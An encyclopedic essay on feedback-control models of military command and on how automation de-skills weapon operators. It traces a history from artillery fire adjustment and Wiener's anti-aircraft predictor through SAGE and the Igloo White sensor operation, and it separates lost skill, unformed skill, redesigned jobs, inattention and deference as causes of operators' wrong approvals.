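# Cybernetic models of military command and the de-skilling of weapon operators

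## What feedback control and de-skilling mean

Many modern weapons are partly automated. Radars find and follow targets, computers work out where to aim, and software may sort what the sensors pick up and recommend what to attack. A person usually remains responsible for the result, but may not be able to do the job when the automation fails or meets a case its designers did not foresee. Crews of the American Patriot air defence system faced such a situation in 2003, when their missiles brought down friendly aircraft.

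Since the 1940s, engineers and officers have described weapons, crews and whole armies as feedback systems in which a person is one component. Researchers who study factory work, and more recently medicine, have asked what happens to people's skill when machines or managers take over the difficult part of a job. They call the result de-skilling, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The practical question depends on unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the automated aid. It can fall even as results with the aid improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, makes the same distinction, noting that a person and machine together are often more capable, while the person alone may be less capable than before. A crew's good record with its equipment running therefore gives a commander little evidence of how the crew would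 manage without it.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, something measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A room thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets a goal of 20 degrees, and a thermometer acts as the sensor. The thermostat compares the reading with the goal and acts by switching the heating on if the room is too cold. Radiators warm up slowly and stay hot after the boiler stops, and this delay makes the room drift past 20 degrees before settling back. Every feedback loop has some delay, and a correction based on an old measurement can overshoot or miss. A servomechanism is a device that drives its output toward a set value by repeatedly correcting the measured error, such as the motors that swing a heavy gun to a chosen angle.

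Artillery works the same way, with people in most of the positions. Gun crews often fire at targets they cannot see. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, divides the work among a forward observer (the "eyes"), a fire direction centre that does the calculations (the "brain") and the guns (the "muscle"). The goal is to land shells on the target. When the observer is unsure of the target's exact position, one gun fires one round. The observer watches where it bursts and measures the error as an angle, in mils, of which there are 6,400 in a full circle. A simple formula turns the angle into a distance on the ground:

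W = (R / 1000) × M

Here R is the range from observer to target in metres, M is the angle in mils and W is the sideways error in metres. If the shell bursts 50 mils to the right of a target 2,000 metres away, it has missed by 100 metres. The observer radios a correction of 100 metres to the left, the fire direction centre works out new settings, and the gun fires again. Once a round lands close enough, all the guns fire together. Students have to land a round that close within three adjustments.

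Radio messages, calculation and the flight of the shell all delay this loop, which gives the enemy time to leave or take cover. An observer who is certain of the target's location can skip the correcting rounds and have every gun fire at once. This saves time and ammunition if the observer is right, but otherwise the whole first volley misses.

### Cybernetics, command and control

After wartime work on anti-aircraft fire, the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the term "cybernetics" for the general study of such loops. It covers control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener derives the word from the Greek for "steersman". He put control and communication together because an order is a message, and whoever gives it needs messages in return to know that others have understood and obeyed. He argued that, for the sender, giving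 an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person.

That idea lets an engineer draw a gunner and a motor as two boxes in one diagram. The diagram is useful, but it doesn't show that the gunner's skill depends on training and practice. A well-maintained motor will turn the gun next year much as it does today, while a gunner who goes a year without judging distances may get worse at it, and one who never learned can't do it at all.

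A machine's speed can also leave even a skilled operator unable to intervene in time. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz recalls Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is over.

Military command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. Military writers disagree about how the two words differ. On the conventional reading, both pass down from the commander to subordinates. Coleman (2022), writing in *Command and Control Terms of Reference* as head of the US Air Force's command and control wing, defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them.

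The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 doctrine manual, *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, keeps that sense of command but reverses the direction of control. Control there is the feedback that shows the commander the gap between the goal and the actual situation. When a battery commander orders a gun to fire, the order is control in Coleman's sense, while control in the manual's sense is the observer's report of where the shell landed. The manual's usage comes from cybernetics, and its notes cite Wiener for it.

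Both usages treat authority as separate from control. Coleman points out that the people or systems carrying out control often act for a commander without having the commander's authority. Conversely, an operator may have full authority to approve an attack but be unable to tell whether it is a mistake.

### Three things people call de-skilling

Artillery observation is one example of how that gap can open. Distance is normally the hardest part of locating a target, and the U.S. Marine Corps teaches its students to estimate it partly from how trees look. At 1,000 metres the trunk and main branches are visible. At 3,000 the branches blend into the foliage, and beyond 5,000 a wood looks smooth and dark. If every observer received a laser rangefinder, they could get the distance by pressing a button.

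An observer who learned the old method but then relied on the laser for ten years may no longer have the skill when the battery dies. De-skilling in the strict sense is this loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice.

A recruit who trained with the laser from the first day never formed the skill and so has none to lose. Writers on medical training call this never-skilling. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) calls it "upskilling inhibition" and attributes it to trainees missing the difficult cases they would have learned from, because the machine keeps supplying the answers. Unformed skill is also harder to notice than lost skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) observes that an assessment that looks for decline will not detect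 that a skill never formed.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the term "mis-skilling", a variant of de-skilling in which a person absorbs the machine's errors as if they were knowledge. For example, a recruit who practised with a badly calibrated rangefinder would learn to misjudge distances with confidence. Tsim and colleagues consider mis-skilling particularly dangerous because it looks like learning, and the person may have to unlearn the error before forming the right habit.

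In the last sense of the word, de-skilling means that the job requires less skill, regardless of what the people doing it know. If every observer carries a laser rangefinder, the army may drop distance estimation from the course, shorten the training and accept recruits it would once have rejected.

This sense of de-skilling is associated with Harry Braverman, an American socialist who had worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) takes its main case from the engineer Frederick Taylor, who set out to transfer machinists' knowledge to management. Cutting metal on a lathe involved twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut, and a good machinist judged them from experience. Taylor spent 26 years testing the combinations, in 30,000 to 50,000 trials, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave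 the best choice for each step. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, meaning that one group decides how to do the work and another carries it out.

Workers in such a job may not have lost any skill themselves. Braverman noted that many of those who filled the new factory jobs came from farms and had never known the craft. The skill had been removed from the job before they arrived, and some of it had moved to the planning office, so Braverman's argument is more than a story of steady decline. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that readers have often reduced his work to a "deskilling thesis" that he himself considered too simple.

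Braverman's explanation, that employers wanted cheaper labour and more control over it, does not fully fit armed forces, which may automate because a missile leaves no time for manual control. His account of how planning work is separated from carrying it out is more applicable. Engineers who write the rules by which a weapon classifies targets make decisions for the operator, perhaps years earlier and far away. According to a trade union journal that Braverman quotes, workers in such an arrangement give up the heart of their craft, which is the knowledge that lets them overcome difficulties arising from variations in tools, materials and conditions. An operator needs much the same knowledge when a weapon encounters a situation it was not designed for.

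Some authors use "de-skilling" more broadly. Schwarz writes of the "de-skilled" moral agent, meaning a person whose capacity for ethical judgement has weakened. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### One wrong approval, five explanations

People can also fail with their skills intact, as in the fictional battle that opens *MCDP 6*. A screen in a command post shows enemy helicopters flying along a single route for six hours in terrible weather. The intelligence chief, a master sergeant, explains that the sensors have mistaken a row of power lines blowing in the wind for aircraft. He has seen this happen before, and his section has checked.

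Nobody fires in the story. Suppose instead that an air defence operator receives the same false contacts with a recommendation to engage them, and approves it.

The operator may once have been able to read the raw sensor picture but lost the ability after years of relying on the software. She may instead have trained on the software from the start and never learned. Or her console may give her no raw data to read, only a helicopter symbol and a button, with someone else having decided long ago what counts as a helicopter. In all three cases, she could not have caught the error from her console.

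With inattention, the operator has the picture in front of her and can read it, but she approves without looking because she is at the end of a long, quiet watch or busy with another contact. In the last case, deference, she looks and notices that hardly anything could fly in this weather and that the contacts all stay on one straight line, but she approves anyway because the system is usually right. The common term "automation bias" is broader than deference, since it covers both following a machine's advice and missing what the machine fails to flag, despite available evidence to the contrary.

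Deference is easy to confuse with faulty skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* treats it as evidence of mis-skilling when clinicians drop a correct first judgement after an AI system gives them wrong advice. But a clinician who began with the right answer had the skill at that moment and deferred to the system. Whether the clinician also learned something wrong from the episode is a separate question.

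The approval looks the same in the log in each case. One way to tell the cases apart is to show the operator the same evidence again, with plenty of time and the recommendation hidden.

| Reason for the wrong approval | Likely result of the retest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Fails, though she passed earlier in her career | Regular practice without the aid |
| Unformed skill | Fails, and never passed | Teach the unaided task first, including hard cases |
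| Redesigned job | Fails with what the console shows; may pass with the full sensor picture | Change the display, the time allowed or the staffing, or give the check to someone better placed |
| Inattention | Passes once she looks | Shorter watches, lighter workload, better alerts |
| Deference | Passes, then gives way when the recommendation returns | Practice against faulty recommendations, honest error rates, real freedom to refuse |

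A remedy that doesn't match the operator's problem can be useless or even harmful. A refresher course in reading sensor pictures would do little for an operator who read the picture correctly but deferred to the machine. Telling operators to distrust the machine may harm one who cannot read the picture, because she has no reading of her own to use instead and may start refusing sound recommendations. The right remedy also depends on experience. Tsim and colleagues would keep AI away from a second-year medical student working out the causes of a patient's chest pain, but would let a senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients use it.

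Deference and lack of skill will often occur together. An operator who always defers may lose her skill for lack of practice, and one who never acquired the skill has good reason to defer. Supervisors may not notice this. Tsim and colleagues warn that a trainee who passively accepts an AI system's output looks just like one who is weighing it.

They have also proposed, but not yet run, a trial to test whether such distinctions are useful. Researchers would sort trainees by whether their errors in handing work to AI leave a skill unformed or build a faulty one, then randomly assign them to one of two courses, each aimed at one kind of error. If the errors really differ, each course should help only the trainees it was meant for. If both courses help everyone equally, the distinction fails.

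## The gunner as a component: anti-aircraft fire control, 1925 to 1945

Anti-aircraft gunners could rarely correct a miss as artillery observers do, because their targets, unlike most artillery targets, kept moving. In the 1930s, a bomber flew hundreds or thousands of metres while a shell climbed towards it, so the crew had to aim at a point ahead of the plane. Fire control is the work of finding that point and aiming the gun at it. Between 1925 and 1945, American engineers moved most of this work into machinery and began to describe the remaining soldiers as parts of the mechanism.

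### Aiming at where the aircraft will be

The crew first tracks the aircraft, measuring its bearing, its angle above the horizon and its distance. From successive measurements, the crew estimates the aircraft's speed and course and predicts where it will be when the shell arrives. The crew then lays the gun, turning it to the right bearing and elevation, and sets the fuze, a timer that bursts the shell near the aircraft. Heavy guns of the period relied on that burst rather than a direct hit.

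Prediction is the hardest part. Take an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and a shell that needs 20 seconds to reach it. The aircraft covers 2 kilometres in that time. If it flies straight, the crew only has to multiply speed by time. But suppose the pilot starts a gentle turn as the gun fires, with a steady sideways acceleration of 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. The distance from the predicted point is then

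d = ½ × a × t²

where a is the acceleration (0.98 metres per second squared) and t is the time of flight. The answer is 196 metres. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, puts the useful range of a burst at about ten metres. At this rate of turn, a straight-line prediction stays within ten metres for only four and a half seconds.

Faster bombers made the problem worse. By Mindell's figures, gunners had to aim about 750 yards ahead of a bomber flying at 100 miles per hour and 5,000 feet, but 3,660 yards ahead of one flying at 250 miles per hour and 8,000 feet. The slower bomber stayed within effective fire for about two and a half minutes and the faster one for about a minute. Bombers had to fly straight and level to line up their bombsights, for as much as a minute with 1930s equipment. This helped gunners, because the standard method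 of prediction depended on it.

The calculation is also circular, because the crew needs the shell's flight time to predict the aircraft's position, and needs that position to work out the flight time. The solution is to guess and correct. Suppose an aircraft is 5,000 metres away and receding at 100 metres per second, and the shell averages 400 metres per second. A shell would take 12.5 seconds to reach the aircraft's present position. By then the aircraft is at 6,250 metres, which a shell takes 15.6 seconds to reach. Repeating the calculation gives 16.4 seconds, then 16.6, and eventually settles at 16.7. This is a feedback loop inside the calculation, and the machines of the 1930s ran it continuously.

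### Soldiers as servomechanisms

In the mid-1920s, observers in an American battery telephoned their readings to an officer, who entered them by hand into a mechanical calculator and telephoned the results to the guns. This was slow and error-prone. The Sperry Gyroscope Company, which made gyrocompasses and searchlights, replaced the telephone calls with electrical data transmission and then took over the design of the calculator, which the army called a director. Sperry's T-6 of 1930 was the first anti-aircraft director that the US Army formally adopted.

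The T-6 was a box about four feet on a side, mounted on a pedestal. Two men followed the aircraft through telescopes, one for bearing and one for elevation, and a separate range finder supplied the height. The machine converted these readings into a small mechanical model of the aircraft's path over a flat plane and ran the model forward in time. It then found the gun settings with ballistic cams, metal cones whose shape stored the army's firing tables. As a cone turned, a pin slid along it, and the pin's height gave the setting.

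The director took in only three measurements but needed nine operators, not counting those at the range finder and the guns. Most of them watched a dial with two pointers, one showing the actual value of a quantity and the other the desired value, and turned a handwheel until the two matched. One pair of operators found the aircraft's speed by adjusting variable-speed drives, one for north-south movement and one for east-west. Others transferred results from one part of the machine to the next. Each man did what a servomechanism does, and Sperry's engineers called them "manual servo-mechanisms".

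Electric motors could have done some of this work, and on the T-6 they had already replaced two of the operators the previous model required. Sperry preferred people for the rest, partly because it found them more reliable than motors. The company was also planning for wartime, when the army would have to train many recruits quickly. In its 1930 description of the machine, Sperry wrote that the operators needed "little skill or judgment".

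Mindell doubts this. The readings were noisy, and a man turning a handwheel could smooth out a jump that made no sense, whereas a motor would have followed it. Some false inputs could jam or damage the mechanism. The army also found in the field that the directors were difficult to use and that crews were not being properly trained. It responded by asking for fewer operators. The next model, the T-8, needed four, two to track the target and two to match speeds. Motors did the rest. Sperry fitted the motors with magnetic brakes to stop them swinging back and forth around the right value, which suggests to Mindell that worries about stability had held back automation earlier.

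The director removed the need to look up firing tables and work out a lead during an attack. That knowledge moved to the army's ballistics staff, who supplied the tables, and to the machinists, who cut the cams by drilling hundreds of holes to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The gunner's job was redesigned, as jobs were in Taylor's machine shops, but most wartime recruits lost no skill because they had never learned to work out a lead. They could hardly have judged a two-mile lead by eye.

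Other skills mattered more than before. An operator still had to keep a telescope steadily on a moving aircraft, because the director registered a jerk of the hand as a change of course. The range finder was even harder to use. Its operator judged distance by bringing two images together, and Mindell reports that the readings depended heavily on skill and changed from day to day even with the same operator. By the late 1930s, Sperry had reduced the director's other errors so much that the greatest uncertainty was the varying time crews took to set the fuzes and load the shells. Machines existed for this work, but crews refused to use them for fear of losing fingers.

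Radar gave operators new tasks. Early naval sets could not lock onto an aircraft, so sailors turned the antenna by hand, picked the echo out of the noise and cranked the readings into directors that had been designed for telescopes. They often had to switch between radar and telescope, which threatened to overload their attention. When the US Navy tried radar with its main anti-aircraft director aboard the USS Roe in September 1941, the shooting was "entirely wild". Samuel Caldwell, an observer from the government's research committee, blamed the crew's lack of training, while the ship's gunnery officer blamed the computer for not reaching a solution.

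A few officers could do much more with the new equipment. Edwin Hooper, who had studied servomechanisms at MIT, joined the battleship Washington, moved the radar display to a better place and built a motor to drive the antenna. In November 1942, with Hooper at the gun controls, the ship sank the Japanese battleship Kirishima. Hooper later said he understood the control loop's behaviour from his studies. Few gunnery officers had that background, and a ship was easier to hit than an aircraft.

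### Wiener and Bigelow's predictor

Sperry's gun directors calculated a bomber's future position as if it would fly straight. Wiener wanted to predict the paths of bombers that changed course. In December 1940 the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organised American wartime science, gave him a contract, and he hired the engineer Julian Bigelow to help.

Their first design followed smooth curves well but went into violent oscillation when the path had a sharp corner. Wiener concluded that this was a fundamental trade-off and turned to statistics. The second design took in the record of the aircraft's recent positions and measured how strongly its past movements correlated with its later ones. It then chose the prediction with the smallest mean-square error, which is the average of

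(actual position − predicted position)²

Suppose an aircraft weaves around a straight course and is now 100 metres to the right of it. If the correlation between its offsets at one moment and 20 seconds later is 0.3, the best simple rule is to multiply the present offset by 0.3 and aim 30 metres to the right. If the correlation is −0.5, because the pilot tends to swing back, the rule gives 50 metres to the left. If the correlation is zero, the offset doesn't help, and the best aim is along the straight course, as it would be with a simpler predictor. Wiener's network applied this idea to a stretch of past positions and kept revising its predictions as it compared them with the aircraft's actual path.

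In July 1942, Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor to NDRC members, including George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who operated it and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's fire control section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview in Cabinet magazine (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison said the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. According to the interview, it also had to learn each pilot afresh because data from one pilot did not predict another very successfully.

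The most important comparison was with a rival design by Hendrik Bode, also of Bell Labs, whose method for curved flight was far simpler. On recorded flight paths, Wiener's design did only slightly better. Wiener objected that the test had used just two paths and that a fair one would need ten or a hundred. Two paths were indeed very few, but a small advantage could not justify a large and complex electronic network. The design also had other faults, including mathematics that assumed a very long record of past movement, when a crew might have only a few seconds of tracking before it had to fire.

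Mean-square error was also the wrong measure for a gun. A predictor that misses by 8 metres nine times out of ten and by 400 metres the tenth time has a root-mean-square error of about 127 metres. A predictor that always misses by 50 metres has a root-mean-square error of 50, so it is better by Wiener's criterion. But if a shell must burst within ten metres of the target to be useful, the first predictor succeeds nine times out of ten and the second never does.

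Bigelow came to believe that the method had no practical use in fire control at that time, and the NDRC ended the project in January 1943. Mindell finds the decision a little odd because Wiener's two contracts had cost only about $30,000. He suspects that Wiener also fitted badly into the committee's culture, though the surviving documents do not confirm it. Engineers still built on Wiener's report on the theory after the war to extract signals from noise.

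### Two accounts of where the idea came from

In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) argues that working on the predictor changed how Wiener thought about people. Gunners could not see or question the enemy pilot and had only the aircraft's movements to go on. The prediction was the same whether a regular sway came from the pilot, the wind or a flaw in the design, so Wiener treated pilot and aircraft together as one servomechanism. There were also delays between the gunner deciding to turn the gun and moving the controls, and between moving the controls and the gun's response. Wiener could analyse these in the same way. On Galison's account, Wiener extended his model of the enemy to his own side, and then to people in general.

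*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. The paper holds that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides the next action. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a gun does not, because reaching a goal is no part of how a gun works. The paper also sorts behaviour by how much prediction it needs. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Anti-aircraft gunners likewise have to predict the paths of both the aircraft and the shell.

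The paper also describes faulty feedback, in which a machine following a moving light overshoots it, corrects too hard in the other direction and swings in ever larger arcs. The three men saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition ruled out nothing, since even a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that a roulette wheel with a hidden weight was purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile, which actively corrects itself. For an account of gunners, the more important limitation is that the 1943 method deliberately excludes an object's internal structure and covers only its inputs and outputs, so it leaves out a gunner's training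 and practice.

Mindell credits Wiener with the most powerful expression of these ideas, but not with originating them. Sperry's engineers were calling their own crews servomechanisms in 1930, ten years before Wiener worked on fire control. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer on the NDRC, wrote to Weaver that the committee should measure "the human being as a servo". Wiener first mentioned the human operator as a feedback element about a year later. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Labs analysed the stability of a tracking loop that included the operator's eye, brain and muscles. Wiener rarely cited such work in his writings on cybernetics.

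These dates weaken one part of Galison's story. Sperry had no enemy pilot to model when it made soldiers into links between gears; it was filling gaps in a machine for an army that expected to train recruits quickly. Galison may well be right about how Wiener arrived at the idea, and Wiener carried it much further than the engineers did. Pickering divides the credit similarly in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. He writes that feedback had long been important in engineering, and that the new step was to extend it to animals, people and intentional action. Wiener also benefited from other researchers' secrecy, since he was free to publish from early 1943, while many NDRC researchers stayed silent until at least 1945. Military planners later applied the same language to entire command systems.

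Hazen's proposal led to a research programme in which psychologists tested how practice, noise, drugs and the size of a control knob affected tracking. The researchers also hoped to identify men who would fail under fire. In one experiment, they examined five British sailors who had operated fire control equipment, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. They tried psychiatric interviews, inkblot tests, eye examinations and electric shocks, but could not tell which two had broken down. Five is a tiny sample, but the result showed how much researchers could miss by treating the gunner as a component.

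### How fast a person can track

After the war, engineers found an equation that fits a trained person tracking a target rather well. The American engineer Duane McRuer proposed it, and it became known as the crossover model. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, a report for NASA, summarises it as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. In symbols:

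Y_h(jω) × Y_p(jω) = ω_c × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_h is the response of the human operator and Y_p is that of the machine, such as a gun with powered controls. Their product, the open-loop response, relates the gun's movement to the error the operator sees. ω is the frequency of a back-and-forth movement in radians per second, where 2π radians make a full cycle, and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. The term e^(−jωτ) represents a delay of τ seconds, covering the operator's reaction time and any lag in the equipment. Dividing by jω means the error sets the speed of the correction, so a larger error makes the gun turn faster.

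The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the strength of that correction. If it is 4 radians per second, an error of 10 mils makes the gun turn at 40 mils per second. A higher value removes errors sooner, but only up to a point, because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction. At the crossover frequency the correction is exactly as large as the error, so if it is also half a cycle late, the swings sustain themselves. Setting the speed from the error already costs a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds ω_c × τ. The total must stay below half a cycle:

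π/2 + ω_c × τ < π, and therefore ω_c × τ < π/2

*Manual Control II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives a typical human delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4, the product is 0.8, safely below the limit of π/2, or about 1.57. If the target suddenly jumps 10 mils to one side, the gun catches up, overshoots by about 3 mils and settles. If a slow display brings the delay to 0.5 seconds, the product rises to 2. An operator who keeps correcting just as strongly overshoots by 15 mils, then by about 21 in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. To regain control, the operator has to bring the crossover frequency below 3.14, and in practice well below it, by correcting each error more gently, so errors last longer.

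Because of the same limit, anti-aircraft crews could not watch their shells burst and adjust, as an artillery observer does. With a 20-second flight, a crew that corrected continuously from the bursts would need a crossover frequency below 0.08 radians per second. At that frequency one full oscillation takes 80 seconds, but a bomber flying at 250 miles per hour was within effective fire for about 60 seconds. The crew had to track the target through the telescope, where the delay was short, and rely on prediction to account for the shell's flight time.

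*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes that the equation holds only for frequencies near the crossover. It also assumes a highly trained operator who gives the task full attention, so it cannot be used to show what happens without that training or attention. Even under these conditions, the operator changes behaviour to suit the machine, so Jagacinski and Flach suggest that the regularity is more likely to be found in the person and machine together than in the person alone.

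That adaptation is a large part of the skill. In the MIT slides, an operator whose control sets the machine's speed only has to respond in proportion to the error. If the control sets acceleration instead, the operator has to anticipate, reacting to how quickly the error is changing as well as to its size. Pilots dislike doing this and give poor ratings to aircraft that require it. An engineer can often remove the need by adding automatic stabilisation, which makes the aircraft easier to fly. If the stabilisation fails, a pilot who has flown only the stabilised version will have had no practice in that kind of anticipation.

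## Command organised as a control system: the United States, the Soviet Union and China

During the Second World War, a gun director aimed one battery at one aircraft. By 1950 the US Air Force feared mass raids by Soviet bombers carrying atomic bombs, and wanted to direct fighters and missiles against all the bombers at once. This required a much larger feedback loop, with radars across the continent as its sensors and squadrons in place of the gun.

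Bousquet's *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, a history of how science has shaped Western ideas of war, describes this as a change in what commanders did. He follows Gene Rochlin, a writer on computers in organisations, who described older command as an open cycle in which a general set up the battle, gave the order and could then do little to change it. Feedback, which the Marine Corps manual calls control, closed the cycle. Generals had always received messengers, but feedback became so much faster and more detailed that officers began to speak of "command and control" instead of just "command".

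### SAGE

Before automation, American air defence controllers worked with slide rules and marked flight paths in grease on Plexiglas boards, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official history for the Air Defense Command, records estimates from around 1950 that the new radar network would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of attacking bombers. In 1952 a study group of about 30 scientists put the figure at 20 per cent at best. They thought automatic control, together with better interceptors and missiles, could raise it to 60 to 70 per cent.

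General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought the money for air defence would be better spent on bombers that could strike Soviet airfields. He told Congress in 1953 that a defence was highly capable if it stopped 25 per cent of attackers, since the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. Losses like those can end a conventional campaign, in which the same crews have to return night after night. But an attacker with atomic bombs may need only one raid, and if 100 bombers set out and the defenders stop 25, 75 still arrive. Opposition to the spending within the Eisenhower administration faded after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

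The University of Michigan proposed a less automatic system that would link electronic displays across a wide area. The British had already built displays of this kind, which gave human controllers more information. The head of the Air Defense Command favoured the Michigan plan because it could be ready sooner, but the Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which came out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

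SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a computer in a direction centre. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three engineers who worked on the system, described its operation in *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*. Radars on land, ships, aircraft and offshore platforms sent in positions, mostly as digital pulses over telephone lines, and height finders added altitude. Flight plans, weather reports and news of which fighters and missiles were ready arrived by teletype or telephone. Someone had to punch voice reports onto cards or key them in.

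The computer placed all these reports on a single map, joined successive positions into tracks and worked out each aircraft's speed and heading. It ran a program of 75,000 instructions, repeating every part at least once a minute and many parts every few seconds. Because a breakdown would have left the sector undefended, each centre had two identical computers. The active one sent changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so that it could take over almost unnoticed.

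More than 100 officers and airmen worked at each SAGE centre. Tracking operators watched all the traffic and passed unidentified aircraft to an identification section, according to the *SAGE Talk Transcript*, a description of the system from its years in service. An aircraft that kept to its flight plan, within a margin for weather and pilot error, counted as friendly. If it strayed, operators tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed, a fighter took off to look at it. Operators entered their choices by pointing a light gun at a blip on the screen or pressing keys.

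Officers also decided which weapons to commit. The computer then calculated where a fighter or missile could meet the target and sent guidance over a data link. The next radar reports showed whether the two were converging, and the computer revised the guidance, closing the feedback loop.

Everett and colleagues gave people the tasks they thought people did better than machines, such as recognising certain patterns, identifying aircraft and committing weapons. The machine took over the plotters' work, and much of identification became a comparison with a list. Operators gave the computer instructions, but it could also reject them, and a small display on the console could show the operator why.

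The engineers pointed out that most of the computer's tasks ran in a feedback loop, so a passing error usually corrected itself. The next radar report corrects an error in an aircraft's position, but if an operator mistakenly identifies an airliner as hostile, later reports do not correct the label.

### SAGE under test

SAGE never faced a real attack, so the best evidence of how well it worked comes from Sky Shield, three exercises between 1960 and 1962 in which the United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft while friendly bombers simulated an attack. Most of the results remained secret until 1997. Smithsonian magazine reports that nearly half the low-flying bombers escaped detection and that 40 per cent of those detected were then lost from tracking, which would leave little more than 30 per cent for the defenders to aim at. Overall, the defenders would have intercepted no more than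 a quarter of the attackers. Vandenberg had called that level highly capable, but it was less than half of what the study group had hoped for.

Some of the attackers dropped chaff, metal-coated filaments that fill radar screens with false echoes. It degraded SAGE so badly that crews had to track by hand, and the bombers stayed hidden until they were well within range to release their bombs. This was a rare test of how crews performed without the computer's help. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because SAGE had been in service for only a few years and many controllers had presumably learned to track by hand before it arrived. The chaff may have left neither the crews nor the computer with a usable radar picture.

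The exercises measured the defence imperfectly. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded it, said that flight safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many results. A real enemy would also have flown lower, where radar coverage was weakest. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, finds that the exercises also exposed weaknesses in the bomber force's tactics and prompted it to replace high-altitude formations with single bombers flying low. The defence was evidently good enough at high altitude to justify the change.

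By then the Soviet Union was putting its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Volmar (2019) traces the programme's decline in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*. In 1955 the Air Force had planned 46 direction centres, but it completed only 22 and was closing some while others were still opening. The centres were also easy targets for missiles, so in 1962 the Air Force planned hand-operated command posts at some radar sites, where people could direct an air battle without a computer if a direction centre was lost. Later in the decade it gave these posts computers as well.

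### The automated battlefield and Igloo White

The US Army general William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, believed that they had ample firepower and mobility but too often could not find the enemy. In an October 1969 speech, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he said that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", where data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. He expected the first shot to kill nearly every time, so the Army would need fewer troops to pin an enemy down.

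Westmoreland's system would show commanders the whole battlefield, down to squads and platoons, and help them decide in time, but he did not propose to automate the commander. He also expected a continuing need for skilled soldiers and for mobile troops who could drive the enemy into a good position for attack.

An Air Force operation in Laos already resembled his forecast. North Vietnam was sending troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam, took up a proposal from a group of university scientists to watch the trail with sensors and attack whatever they detected. Westmoreland at first called the wider barrier plan "a noble idea" but highly theoretical, since no fence works without men to cover it. But in early 1968 sensors proved very effective in tracking the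 enemy around the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh.

The operation in Laos, Igloo White, ran from 1967 to 1972. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the loop worked. Aircraft dropped sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive. Some hung in trees to detect sound, and others stuck in the ground to detect vibrations. Their signals were weak, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a surveillance centre in Thailand. Computers there held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, its speed and direction became clear.

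If a truck passes two sensors 500 metres apart, and the second responds 90 seconds after the first, the truck is moving at about 5.6 metres per second. In five minutes it should be about 1.7 kilometres farther along the road. This is the anti-aircraft gunner's prediction problem with a slower target and a road that limits where the target can go.

*We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), describes the attack that followed. The convoy appeared on a screen as a moving white "worm". The centre radioed coordinates to jets, whose computers guided them to the right square on the map. The centre's computers could also release the bombs, while the pilot sat and watched. The process normally took no more than five minutes, after which the worm disappeared.

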